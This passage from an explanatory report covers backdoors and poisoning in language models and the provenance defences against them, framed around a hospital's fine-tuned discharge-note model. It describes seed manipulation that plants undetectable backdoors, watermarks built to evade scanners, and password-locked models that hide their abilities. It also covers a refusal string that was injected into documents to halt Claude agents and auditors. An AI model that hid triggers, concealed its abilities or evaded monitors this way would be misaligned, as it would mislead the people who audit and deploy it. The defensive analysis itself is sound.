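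The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a few random samples. The main assumptions are that the true answers follow one of the simple patterns the method covers and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Clinical letters meet neither condition. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the results include nothing a hospital could run today.

### Suppliers and permissions

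The easiest measure is to use a model that fewer strangers have altered. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their name, which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. All of these models differ from the original, so a difference in the weights is not evidence of a backdoor. A user who takes the original developer's weights gives up the modification but has one less party to trust. The hospital could go further and train its own adapter, if it has the staff and enough letters to train it on.

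It could also run a second model from an unrelated supplier and compare the doses. A backdoor would then go unnoticed only if both models made the same mistake on the same letter. Running both models takes roughly twice the computation, plus the time to resolve disagreements. If the models disagree on 3% of 200 letters a day, a pharmacist has six more letters to check.

But two suppliers may be less independent than they look. Both may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, fine-tuned the same base model or bought synthetic data from the same seller. Few studies have measured how often separately made models share a backdoor, so the hospital should ask both suppliers about their base models and data before it relies much on having two suppliers for protection.

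For agents, permissions matter more than any of the treatments above. An agent that has no access to payments can't transfer money, whatever its trigger. Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, states that the limits have to hold when the model itself makes the harmful request. An instruction in the prompt doesn't meet this requirement, because a backdoored model can ignore it. The software that carries out the agent's commands has to enforce the limit, for instance by blocking unknown network addresses or asking a person to approve each deletion. With these limits, the agent does less and interrupts people more, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

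Someone should also monitor the model while it is in use.

The hospital's model has no tools, so restricting its permissions would not stop it from writing a wrong dose. A short, ordinary program could compare every dose and allergy in the draft with the patient's prescription record and hold back any note that doesn't match. The program would catch accidental errors as well as planted ones, but the doctor would still have to check for urgent findings that the model left out.

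## Recording and proving a model's origin

Good records of where the hospital's model came from, known as its provenance, can rule out kinds of tampering that tests might miss. They can show that the base weights are the ones the developer released, that the supplier used the letters the hospital handed over, and that nobody has replaced the compressed file since. For this to work, each record has to identify exactly what the previous step produced, and someone has to check that the records match.

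### Hashes, signatures and dataset commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. A hospital that knows the right hash can download the weights from any website and check them within minutes. But it has to get the hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash listed next to it.

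A digital signature helps with this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The hospital still has to know that the key belongs to the developer. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, lets people sign without keeping a long-lived key that they could lose. The signer logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names the account and records the signature in a public log. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign in its owner's name.

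A single hash can also cover a whole dataset, but then nobody can check one record without having all the others. A Merkle tree removes this limitation. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, gives a worked example for a set of traffic recordings. Each recording i becomes a leaf

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(IDᵢ ‖ labelᵢ ‖ hash of recordingᵢ ‖ hash of its processed versionᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the parts end to end. A program hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any label changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root. The owner signs the root before training starts, and the training program recomputes it and stops if the two differ.

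The hospital's 20,000 letters would make a tree with 15 levels above the leaves. The supplier could use 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, to prove that one letter belongs to the dataset. The proof reveals nothing useful about the other letters if each leaf also contains a long random number. Without that number, someone could guess the contents of a short letter and test the guess against its hash.

In Dahme's experiment, changing 48 of about 9,600 labels from "truck" to "car" made a small classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. A cryptographic root of the dataset would have exposed the change only if it had been signed beforehand. Signing it afterwards would have protected the wrong labels, so such records do nothing about a labelling firm that plants errors before anyone signs. Dahme therefore overstates their value in calling them the only reliable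 defence.

### What each format records

Several standard formats package hashes and signatures. OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, is made specifically for models. C2PA is a coalition best known for labelling photographs and video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how to use the coalition's signed "Content Credentials" for models. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is used to record how a build service produced a file. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing the components of software, and newer versions can serve as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, base models, code and tools in an AI system.

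| Format | What it records | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The hash of each file in a model's folder, under one signature | The publisher |
| C2PA | A file's hash and its "ingredients", such as a base model, a dataset or an earlier checkpoint | Whoever signs the credential |
| SLSA provenance | The build service, source code, and settings that produced a file | The build service |
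| SPDX 3 | Components and licences, with extra fields for how a model was trained, how people collected the data, and known biases | The document's author |
| CycloneDX | Components, a description of the model and its datasets, and a "pedigree" of the versions it came from | The document's author |

A large model usually comes as many files, and only some of them hold the weights, so it matters that the signature covers the whole folder. If it covered only the weights, an attacker could change the prompt template or the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, and the signature would still be valid.

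C2PA is the most specific about adapters. It treats a LoRA adapter as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. When the adapter and base model run together, the record can describe them as one fine-tuned model or as two models working jointly. C2PA considers the second option more explicit but repetitive, and has not yet published guidance on representing combined models. It also recommends that each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) have its own record, listing the previous checkpoint and the data used since. An investigator could then find the first checkpoint that shows a backdoor. These records are often stored in a separate file, so a buyer who copies only the weights may lose them.

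SLSA's levels describe how far to trust the build service. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build can't affect another and the code being built can't reach the signing key. A model publisher could treat a training job as the build, with the base weights and data as its inputs.

A bill of materials is the broadest record of a model's origin, but it proves the least by itself. An entry such as "clinical letters, version 3" doesn't show which letters the supplier used, or that it used them at all. The entry needs a hash that matches the dataset's signed root. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker could edit the list as well as the files it describes. It suggests signing the list too. Even an incomplete list can help a hospital that learns of a poisoned dataset quickly check whether any of its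 models used it.

### From base weights to the hospital's server

The table follows the hospital's model from the developer to the ward.

| Step | Record to check | Substitution it would catch | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the base model | The developer's signature over the whole folder | A website serves altered weights or a different prompt template | A backdoor in the weights the developer signed |
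| Collect the adapter's training data | A Merkle root signed by whoever supplied the letters | Someone adds, removes or edits a letter after signing | Letters with wrong doses that were there from the start |
| Train the adapter | A signed statement with the hashes of the base model, data root, training code and finished adapter | Someone swaps the adapter after training, or passes off one made for another base model | A supplier that lies about the data it used |
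| Compress the model | The hospital's record of the input, tool, settings and output | Someone replaces the 4-bit file | A tampered compression tool |
| Compile the model | SLSA provenance for the compiler; hashes of its input and output | Someone installs a compiler built from the wrong source | Malicious code in the right source |
| Run the model | Hashes checked each time the server loads the files | Someone replaces a file on the server | Changes in memory, or to a prompt template that nobody hashed |

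Version names are not precise enough to connect these steps. If the supplier states only that it used "the 8-billion-parameter base model", an attacker could give the supplier an altered copy and the records would still appear to match. With hashes, the hospital can confirm that the supplier started training from exactly the weights the developer signed.

Compression is probably the easiest step to check independently. Many compression methods always give the same output from the same input and settings, so a colleague can repeat the compression on another machine and compare hashes. The colleague should get the compression tool separately, because otherwise both machines could run the same tampered version.

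The supplier's own statement about training is the weakest part of the record. Everyone else can compare hashes, but only the supplier knows whether it trained on the letters it named. We look first at how ordinary signed records held up in a real attack, then at stronger evidence for the training step.

### What the Miasma attacks did to signed records

A signature shows who released a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the file is harmless. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages and signs the backdoored weights, every check will still pass. C2PA therefore claims too much when it writes that a model trained with protected data and software "can then be used to make secure predictions".

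In 2026, attackers obtained valid provenance records for malicious software. They targeted software packages, but model publishers can use the same signing services. Miasma is a worm that steals developers' passwords and access tokens, then uses them to spread to other projects. It reached Microsoft in June, and accounts differ on whether what it planted there had valid attestations. Bansal writes in *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* that it compromised 73 Microsoft packages and exploited SLSA attestations to get past integrity checks. Cloudsmith's *The Miasma worm's path of destruction* covers the Microsoft attack together with one on Red Hat, so readers could easily assume that both involved signed builds.

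The forensic reports describe separate events.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the attacker did | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages | Uploaded three malicious versions with a stolen token | None |
| 1 June | 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the equivalent for JavaScript | Ran an altered release job from Red Hat's own code repositories | Valid on all 96 malicious versions |
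| 5 June | A Microsoft source-code repository, also for durabletask | Added malicious files to the source code | None to check, because the attacker built no package |

The May attack on Microsoft's durabletask package bypassed the company's build process, as Kurmi (2026) found in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*. OpenSourceMalware found no release or build in Microsoft's repository matching the malicious versions. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* reports that PyPI showed no provenance for any version of the package, clean or malicious. Wiz's *durabletask* traces the attack to a compromised GitHub account and notes that the project kept its PyPI token among its GitHub secrets.

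In the June attack, the malicious files ran when a developer opened the project in certain coding tools. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, and Pires, Zi and colleagues, in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*, describe the change to the source code. The 73 repositories in the second title are those that GitHub disabled afterwards. Kurmi describes a malicious change to only one of them, durabletask.

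The valid attestations were on the Red Hat packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* and BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) both examined them, and Microsoft (2026) also calls them authentic. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attacker used a compromised GitHub account but doesn't mention provenance. Bansal therefore seems to have confused two victims. The evidence on Microsoft's May packages is good but comes mainly from SafeDep, the only one of these investigators to report directly on those packages' attestations.

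The word "forged" may also cause some confusion. Microsoft uses it for the attestations the worm made when it republished other packages. The worm signed these through Sigstore with stolen credentials, so the signatures might well have passed a check.

SafeDep compared the attestation for a malicious Red Hat package with that for the previous clean version. Both named the same repository and release job, but the clean package came from the main branch and the malicious one from a branch with a random-looking name. BoostSecurity found that one such branch had existed for only about a second. npm checked the repository and the job's filename but not the branch, so it accepted the malicious packages. The signed attestations recorded the branch, so a buyer who insisted on the main branch would have rejected those packages.

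That rule would not have worked three weeks earlier, when attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The attestations named the correct repository, job and main branch. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers corrupted files that the real release job later used, then took the job's signing credentials from memory. Some reports said these packages had Level 3 attestations, but the build platform met only Level 2, and a Level 3 platform would have blocked this method of attack.

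A Level 3 platform still builds whatever source code it receives. Microsoft (2026) found that packages from a July attack on AsyncAPI, another software project, had valid provenance even though they were built from unauthorised changes. SLSA's newer Source Track addresses this by recording how a change got into the source, including whether anyone reviewed it.

Missing records can also be a warning, but only if a project normally has them. Neither the genuine versions of durabletask nor the malicious ones had provenance, so a buyer who rejected every package without it would have rejected them all.

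A record that doesn't stop an attack can still help people investigate it. Attackers compromised ultralytics, a computer-vision package, in 2024, and PyPI (2024) credited the publishing records with letting people follow the attack as it happened.

The hospital should therefore agree on the expected values in advance, including the signer, base-model hash, data root, training code and job. It can then compare each value with the attestation instead of only checking that the signature is valid. An attacker who controls the supplier's training job could still produce an attestation that matches every value.

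### Repeating the training

To catch a false statement about training, someone has to check the training itself. SLSA suggests that independent "rebuilders" build software from the same source and compare the results, which for a model means training it again.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a cheaper option called proof of training data. The trainer gives a verifier the data in the order used, the code and settings, the random seed and a series of checkpoints W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. The verifier picks an interval, starts from Wᵢ, repeats the training steps and checks that

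distance(rerun from Wᵢ, Wᵢ₊₁) ≤ ε

where ε allows for small rounding differences between machines. Proof of learning, an earlier scheme from 2021, also relied on rerunning selected intervals, and researchers later found ways to make false records that passed.

Choi and colleagues added a test that uses memorisation. A model fits examples unusually well just after training on them, then partly forgets them. If the supplier used certain letters between two checkpoints, as it claims, the model should improve more on those letters in that interval than on others. Letters listed but never used would not show the same improvement. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

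A supplier hiding a backdoor would tell the opposite lie, by training on poisoned letters and leaving them off the list. The verifier can't test whether the model memorised letters that the verifier has never seen, so it has to rerun the training interval in which the supplier used them. If the supplier tampered with only one of 100 intervals and the verifier reruns five at random, it has a 5% chance of choosing that one. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed could easily fit into one interval of a large training run.

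The hospital's adapter is small enough to check completely by rerunning its training. If the base model has 8 billion parameters and each of the 20,000 letters has 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data takes roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or about an hour and a half on a data-centre GPU that performs 200 trillion a second. The full rerun would probably cost less than having pharmacists read the test letters.

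The tolerance ε still leaves some room to cheat. A test that averages differences over all the weights might miss an edit as small as those Lazarus makes. Requiring an exact match would prevent this, but an honest run could then fail the test, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way around this in 2024. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the final weights need and rounds the results at set points. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the trainer logs the direction and the auditor copies it. The auditor should copy it only when its own value is also close to the boundary, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could use the log to manipulate the result.

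"Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" reports that repeating the same training on three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The trainer and an auditor who repeats the training can each put their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare roots. If the roots differ, they can search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints.

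The auditor has to pay for a second training run, and the trainer has to store the rounding log. This would be extremely expensive for the most advanced models. The auditor also needs the training data, which a supplier of clinical letters may have no right to share.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier keep the data private. The supplier publishes commitments to its data and finished weights, then proves that the agreed training procedure produces those weights from that data. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the letters or the weights. If the proof system is sound, the supplier would have to break the underlying cryptography to pass off different weights.

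Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps. At that rate, proving one pass over 20,000 letters in batches of 16 would take 13 days, even for a model 800 times smaller than the hospital's hypothetical one.

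Proving time depends heavily on the system's design. The paper on zkDL, another system, reported proofs in under a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. All these figures are a couple of years old, and newer systems may do better.

Proving that a model produced a single answer is easier than proving a whole training run. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that zkLLM could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. A hospital that uses an outside service to write discharge notes could use such a proof to confirm that the service ran the audited weights, but at that speed it could not check every note.

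These proofs can also fail because of flaws in their design or code. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to make a standard type of proof system accept a false statement about a specially constructed program. The verifier, rather than the supplier, should therefore choose the training program, and an independent reviewer should check the proof software.

### Attestation by secure hardware

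Hardware attestation takes far fewer resources. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. The hospital can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If the training program also records the hashes of its data and finished weights, the attestation can link the software, data and weights. Nvidia's H100 is one of the AI chips that support attestation.

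In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the protected mode slowed models of up to about 70 billion parameters on Nvidia chips. The slowdown was less than 7% for most ordinary requests, and almost zero for large models. The tests used finished models answering questions. Training on many chips could slow down more, because the protection has to cover the large amount of data the chips exchange.

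The hash describes the program when it starts, so the attestation may still look correct if someone later exploits a flaw to take the program over. Physical attacks are a bigger worry. In 2025, TEE.fail showed how to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack recovered attestation keys from Intel processors, which made it possible to produce convincing attestations for machines that were not protected. It also undermined Nvidia's protection, which relies on the processor as well as the GPU.

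Such an attack requires physical access to the machine, which a supplier has when it trains on its own server. The hospital would get better evidence from a data centre that the supplier doesn't control, although it would then have to trust the data centre.

### Who chose the random numbers

Training uses random numbers for steps such as setting some of the initial weights and shuffling the examples. A supplier that chooses these numbers can influence the result without changing the data or the code. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in an image classifier using only clean examples, by choosing the order in which the model saw them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that tampering with the random numbers can also plant an undetectable backdoor in a random-feature model.

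Repeating the training does not catch a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training. If the auditor uses the supplier's random numbers, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor and the weights will match perfectly. Testing whether the numbers look random doesn't help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues designed their tampered numbers to look random to any efficient test. A hospital buying the model therefore has to know how the supplier generated the numbers.

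Choi and colleagues' protocol therefore makes the trainer commit to its seed beforehand. A stricter version would prevent the trainer from choosing the seed at all:

seed = SHA-256(data root ‖ hash of the training code ‖ r)

Here r is a random number that the hospital reveals only after the supplier has committed to the data and code. A public random-number generator produces every random number in training from the seed. Without r, the supplier could keep making harmless edits to one letter and recomputing the seed until it found one that suited it. The hospital should give out one r per training run and ask for an explanation of any restart, or the supplier could discard runs until it got a seed it liked.

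### An honest run on poisoned data

With an agreed seed, the supplier could prove that

Train(data, code, seed) = weights

and the adapter could still halve the dose of one drug. If 50 of the letters teach it to do so, honest training will produce a model that does so. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the supplier carried out the training correctly, and a secure chip would sign the result.

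The supplier could also prove facts about the data, for instance that every letter has a signature from a particular clinic, or that the supplier ran an agreed filter on the whole dataset. But a clinic can sign a letter that contains a wrong dose, and proving that the filter ran doesn't make it catch more.

The proof does tell the hospital which data is worth examining. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of the data they use and where it came from. These records are most useful when an auditor can open the files behind the hashes. Running the 20,000 letters back through the finished model is a much better check once the hospital knows the supplier hasn't left any out. If the supplier can't share the letters, an independent auditor could run the check at the supplier's offices and sign the result.

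For an adapter this small, a full rerun with a seed the hospital helped to choose is probably the best value. The hospital needs to write this into the contract before training starts, because it can't help choose the seed afterwards.

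## Disclosing hidden behaviours, intended and discovered

Suppose the hospital's scanner recovers an odd question that makes the adapter answer "Without a doubt". The supplier explains that it planted the question to catch rivals who copy its work. This may well be true, but an attacker would give the same explanation. Signed training records wouldn't confirm the explanation, because they show which data went into the adapter but not why it was included. The supplier could have avoided the problem by declaring the behaviour before anyone found it, though how much it can safely declare depends on what the behaviour is for.

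### Ownership marks

An ownership mark, also called a watermark or fingerprint, lets a developer show that someone else's model is a copy of its own, even with only black-box access to the suspect model.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a backdoor to make an early model watermark. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and trained an image classifier on them along with its normal data. The watermarked classifier gave the assigned label for all 100 images, while an unmarked one did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed (93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without).

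The images alone would prove little, because anyone can run a model on 100 pictures and then claim to have chosen the results. The owner therefore has to commit to the images and labels beforehand. For each secret t, the owner picks a long random number r and publishes a commitment, which in a simple version is

c = SHA-256(t ‖ r)

The published commitment doesn't reveal t, and the owner can't change t later. In a dispute, the owner shows t and r to a judge, who checks that they match the commitment, that the labels are wrong for those images, and that the suspect model outputs nearly all of those labels. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the commitments on a time-stamped public log, so that nobody can invent a key after seeing the model.

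An owner who proves ownership by revealing the secret images can't rely on them again, because anyone who has seen them can retrain a stolen model to label them differently. The owner can plant several sets and reveal one at a time, or use a zero-knowledge proof, but Adi and colleagues think a trustworthy judge is enough for ordinary intellectual-property cases.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, apply a similar idea to language models. The owner writes ten unusual questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". A hash then picks the reply to each question q:

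reply number = SHA-256(q ‖ Q ‖ R) mod 256

Here Q is the full set of questions and R is the list of replies. The owner fine-tunes the model to give these replies, and later claims ownership of any model that answers at least two of the ten questions with the chosen reply. If an unmarked model gives the chosen reply to one question in a thousand, it passes by luck about once in 22,000 tries. A marked model that gives the chosen reply 90% of the time passes almost always.

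The figure of one in 22,000 applies to a single set of questions chosen in advance. Someone who tried 20,000 sets on a public model could expect about one false match, so when the owner chose the questions matters as much as the hash. Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims by asking who can show a mark in the earliest public version of the model.

Marks are also easier to defeat than most of their designers assumed. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against a company that runs a copied model and wants to hide its origin. In eight of them, including Chain & Hash, the attacks stopped every secret query from working and left the model nearly as useful to ordinary users. Nasery and colleagues say they bypassed all ten completely, but in one scheme 35% of the queries still worked. That may be enough for an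 owner to identify the copy, since a test that requires at least two of ten queries to work would then succeed about 91% of the time.

*iSeal* (2025) attributes the weakness of earlier marks to the lack of a secret held outside the model, since a thief has complete control of the model itself. For now, a mark is probably most useful against someone who copies a model without suspecting that it is marked.

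### Whether a scanner would notice a mark

Most marks pair a fixed question with a fixed reply, so Microsoft's scanner should be able to detect them, although Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss them.

Russinovich and colleagues call their mark a "benign form of backdoor" and argue that the usual detectors are ineffective against it because it is benign. That can't be the reason, because a detector has no access to the owner's intentions. A better explanation may be that the mark uses ten questions with different replies, so no single phrase recurs often enough in the model's leaked training text for Microsoft's scanner to pick it out.

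Other searches have found marks. In *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2024) examined six models that other researchers had marked and released. They looked for text that each model was unusually ready to produce, and found the hidden text in all six. Two of the models repeated it endlessly, one of them writing the Japanese word for "hedgehog". This took an hour and a half on one data-centre GPU and needed access to the weights, since the hidden text didn't appear in an ordinary chat window. The search never recovered a trigger, so an auditor with this result would know that someone had planted text in the model, but not what else the trigger might do.

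Scanners have been close to useless for detecting watermarks in image classifiers. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a version of Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 60 watermarked models and 11 of 60 clean ones.

Some watermark designers try to evade scanners. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) uses two backdoor detectors to measure how well a mark stays hidden, and *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) requires a mark to be statistically close to natural text. Owners have good reason to want this, because a thief can run the same detectors. But the same techniques will also hide harmful backdoors. Hoscilowicz and colleagues developed a way to conceal text from their own search and acknowledge that it would suit covert communication as well as proving ownership.

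Some ownership checks need no planted behaviour. Nasery and colleagues give the example of Llama3-V, which its makers withdrew in 2024 after other people's queries suggested it was a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One clue was that both models could read ancient characters from bamboo slips, a skill MiniCPM's developers had taught their model with unpublished data.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, make this kind of comparison systematic. The owner sends ordinary prompts to the suspect model and works out how probable each token of its replies is, first according to the owner's model and then according to several unrelated public models. A small network condenses these numbers into a vector z, and the score is

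score = p × sim(z, c)

where c is the typical vector for the owner's model, sim measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and p compares that similarity with the similarity to the unrelated models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 3% of unrelated models, the method caught every model derived from Qwen2.5-7B and 87% of those derived from Mistral-7B, but only 54% of those derived from Llama-3.1-8B. An owner who checked 1,000 unrelated models would still wrongly suspect about 30 of them, so a match is a reason to investigate and not proof of copying. However, the owner has planted nothing, which leaves nothing to disclose and nothing for the hospital's scanner to find.

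### Published test strings

Until 2026, Anthropic published a string of characters that made its Claude models refuse to answer. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string to test how their software handled a reply that stopped partway through. The string worked like a trigger, but it was not a backdoor because Anthropic disclosed it publicly.

Anthropic attributes such refusals to classifiers that check the reply as the model writes it, so the behaviour may not have been in Claude's weights. If so, a scan of the weights would not find it, although anyone who typed the string would see the effect. If a developer trained a similar string into an open-weight model, a scanner for fixed outputs could well flag it, and the developer's documentation would explain why.

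People soon found other uses for the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could place it in a document or tool output that Claude would read. Claude would then keep refusing until the application removed the string from the conversation. Frichette also links to malware that used the string. The post *Blocking Claude* describes putting it in web pages to stop Claude from reading them.

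Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that such a string can also stop an automated auditor before it runs any tools, and that the log may look as if the job finished normally. If the hospital uses an AI agent to read its training letters, the hospital should count a run that stops early as a failed test.

Frichette reports that the string no longer worked as of May 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation doesn't list it. Anthropic could disable it for everyone because it controls the service. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, so it should put any test string in the software around the model, not in the weights.

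### Functions behind a credential

A developer may want one model to offer more capabilities to some users, such as paying customers or vetted researchers. The simplest method is to require a password in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to train a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains the password and a weak one otherwise. These were test models for studying hidden abilities, like the ones that fooled Taylor and colleagues' auditors. For commercial use, *Locket* (2025) notes that customers can guess or share a password, and that someone with the weights can unlock a feature by fine-tuning.

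To an auditor, a password lock is a backdoor whose trigger makes the model's answers better. A scanner that looks for fixed outputs would probably miss it, because the better answers still differ from one another. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few correct answers is a better test.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes locking some of a model's abilities with a key that is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap, rather than a typed password. These components hold about 5% of the model's parameters. The model works normally in its public arrangement, and the same weights have additional abilities once someone makes the swaps. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, which takes about 5% more computation.

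El Feghali and colleagues tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In one experiment, the rearranged model recalled all 400 invented biographies it had learned, and the public model recalled none. Applying a random part of the key recovered almost nothing until that part exceeded 90% of the key. These models are very small, and they offer no proof that the lock is secure.

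No prompt can switch on these abilities, so black-box tests and searches for trigger phrases would miss them. The weights do contain a trace, though, and a simple check of their sizes partly identified the swappable units, with an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of about 54%. El Feghali and colleagues want to reduce this trace to make the lock stronger, which would also make auditing harder.

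The hospital's adapter supplier couldn't add this kind of lock to an existing base model, because swapping parts of an ordinary model ruins it. Even if the base model's developer had built in the lock, someone would still have to rearrange the weights on the hospital's server, where the usual hash checks would catch any change to the stored file.

Locked functions are fairly easy to disclose, because a developer can keep the credential secret while saying which functions are locked and who may use them. A buyer needs this information, since tests of the unlocked functions don't cover the locked ones.

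### How much an owner should disclose

Ownership marks are harder to disclose. If the owner publishes the secret question, a thief can block it or train the model to answer differently. If the owner says nothing, an auditor who finds the mark may reasonably report it as an attack. Silence also helps real attackers, because if developers routinely hide marks in their models, anyone caught with a working trigger can claim it was an ownership mark.

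*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar distinction between disclosed and undisclosed loyalties. Customers and critics can respond to a loyalty that a developer writes into its public model spec, which sets out how the model should behave, but not to one that nobody has disclosed. The paper mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, a behaviour that outsiders had to discover for themselves.

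Owners have less to lose from disclosing that a mark exists than they may think. Russinovich et al. and Nasery et al. both assume that a thief knows exactly how the marking method works, and *Construction-Driven Injection* allows for a thief who knows that the model has a mark. A mark that stops working once people know it exists would therefore not meet its designers' own standards.

| What the owner does | What a buyer gains | What remains uncertain |
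|---|---|---|
| Declares that a mark exists | A possible harmless explanation for an alarm | Whether a trigger that someone finds is really the mark |
| Also publishes a commitment to each secret question and reply | A way to check a discovered trigger against the owner's earlier claim | Whether a mark that nobody has found yet is harmless |
| Also gives the secrets to an independent auditor | An outsider's confirmation of what the mark does | Whether the auditor can keep the secrets; whether the owner planted anything else |

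Only the first option has a clear precedent, because researchers have openly released marked models, including the six that Hoscilowicz and colleagues examined. Commitments and independent key-holders are still mostly proposals for settling ownership disputes, and nobody seems to have adopted either as a routine way to inform buyers. Companies that keep their marks secret leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell how many commercial models are marked.

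A commitment would help the hospital assess the question its scanner found. If the supplier can open one that matches the question and dates from before the release, it planned the mark in advance; otherwise, its explanation is much less believable. But an attacker can commit to a harmful trigger just as easily, so someone independent should also test how the model responds to the secret questions.

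Doing all three is probably best. Russinovich and colleagues would rather avoid relying on a trusted third party, and an auditor who holds many companies' secrets would be a tempting target. Still, the owner would lose only its mark in a leak. The owner should make a separate commitment for each question so that it can reveal one without the others. Proving ownership with Chain & Hash, however, requires revealing all ten questions, since each reply depends on the whole set.

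### A model-card entry

A model card is a document that describes a model to its users. The hospital's supplier could add an entry like this one, whose details are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that a copied or modified model came from this adapter. |
| Scope | Adapter version 3.1, with the file hash given above. Ten unusual questions trigger the mark. None of them concerns medicine. |
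| Effect | The reply is a short stock phrase, such as "Without a doubt". The mark does not unlock any ability, call any tool or send any data. |
| Who holds the key | Our head of security and an independent auditor, who has run all ten questions. We published a commitment to each question and reply a week before release. |
| How we tested it | Each question produced its phrase in at least 19 of 20 trials, at full precision and after 4-bit compression. No stock phrase replaced a discharge note in 10,000 ordinary letters. Microsoft's scanner did not flag the adapter. |
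| Other planted behaviours | We planted no others, and the adapter has no test strings or locked functions. We cannot speak for the base model. |

The 10,000 letters matter because producing a stock phrase instead of a discharge note would be a fault even if the mark had an innocent purpose. A dishonest supplier would have to lie in the last field, and a written lie is easier to act on than an omission.

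Current cards have no dedicated fields for most of this. The format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 has sections for intended use, training data, evaluation and caveats. A supplier could mention a mark under caveats, but nothing prompts it to, and there is no field for recording who holds a key.

Leading developers' system cards are much longer, and some cover unwanted hidden behaviour that the developer looked for. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 reports a search for hidden goals. Those results come from investigating the model, whereas the entry above is a statement about the developer's own actions. Anthropic disclosed the refusal string, a deliberate behaviour, in its developer documentation. A buyer who reads only the card should therefore ask the developer whether it has planted anything.

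### When an outsider finds a backdoor

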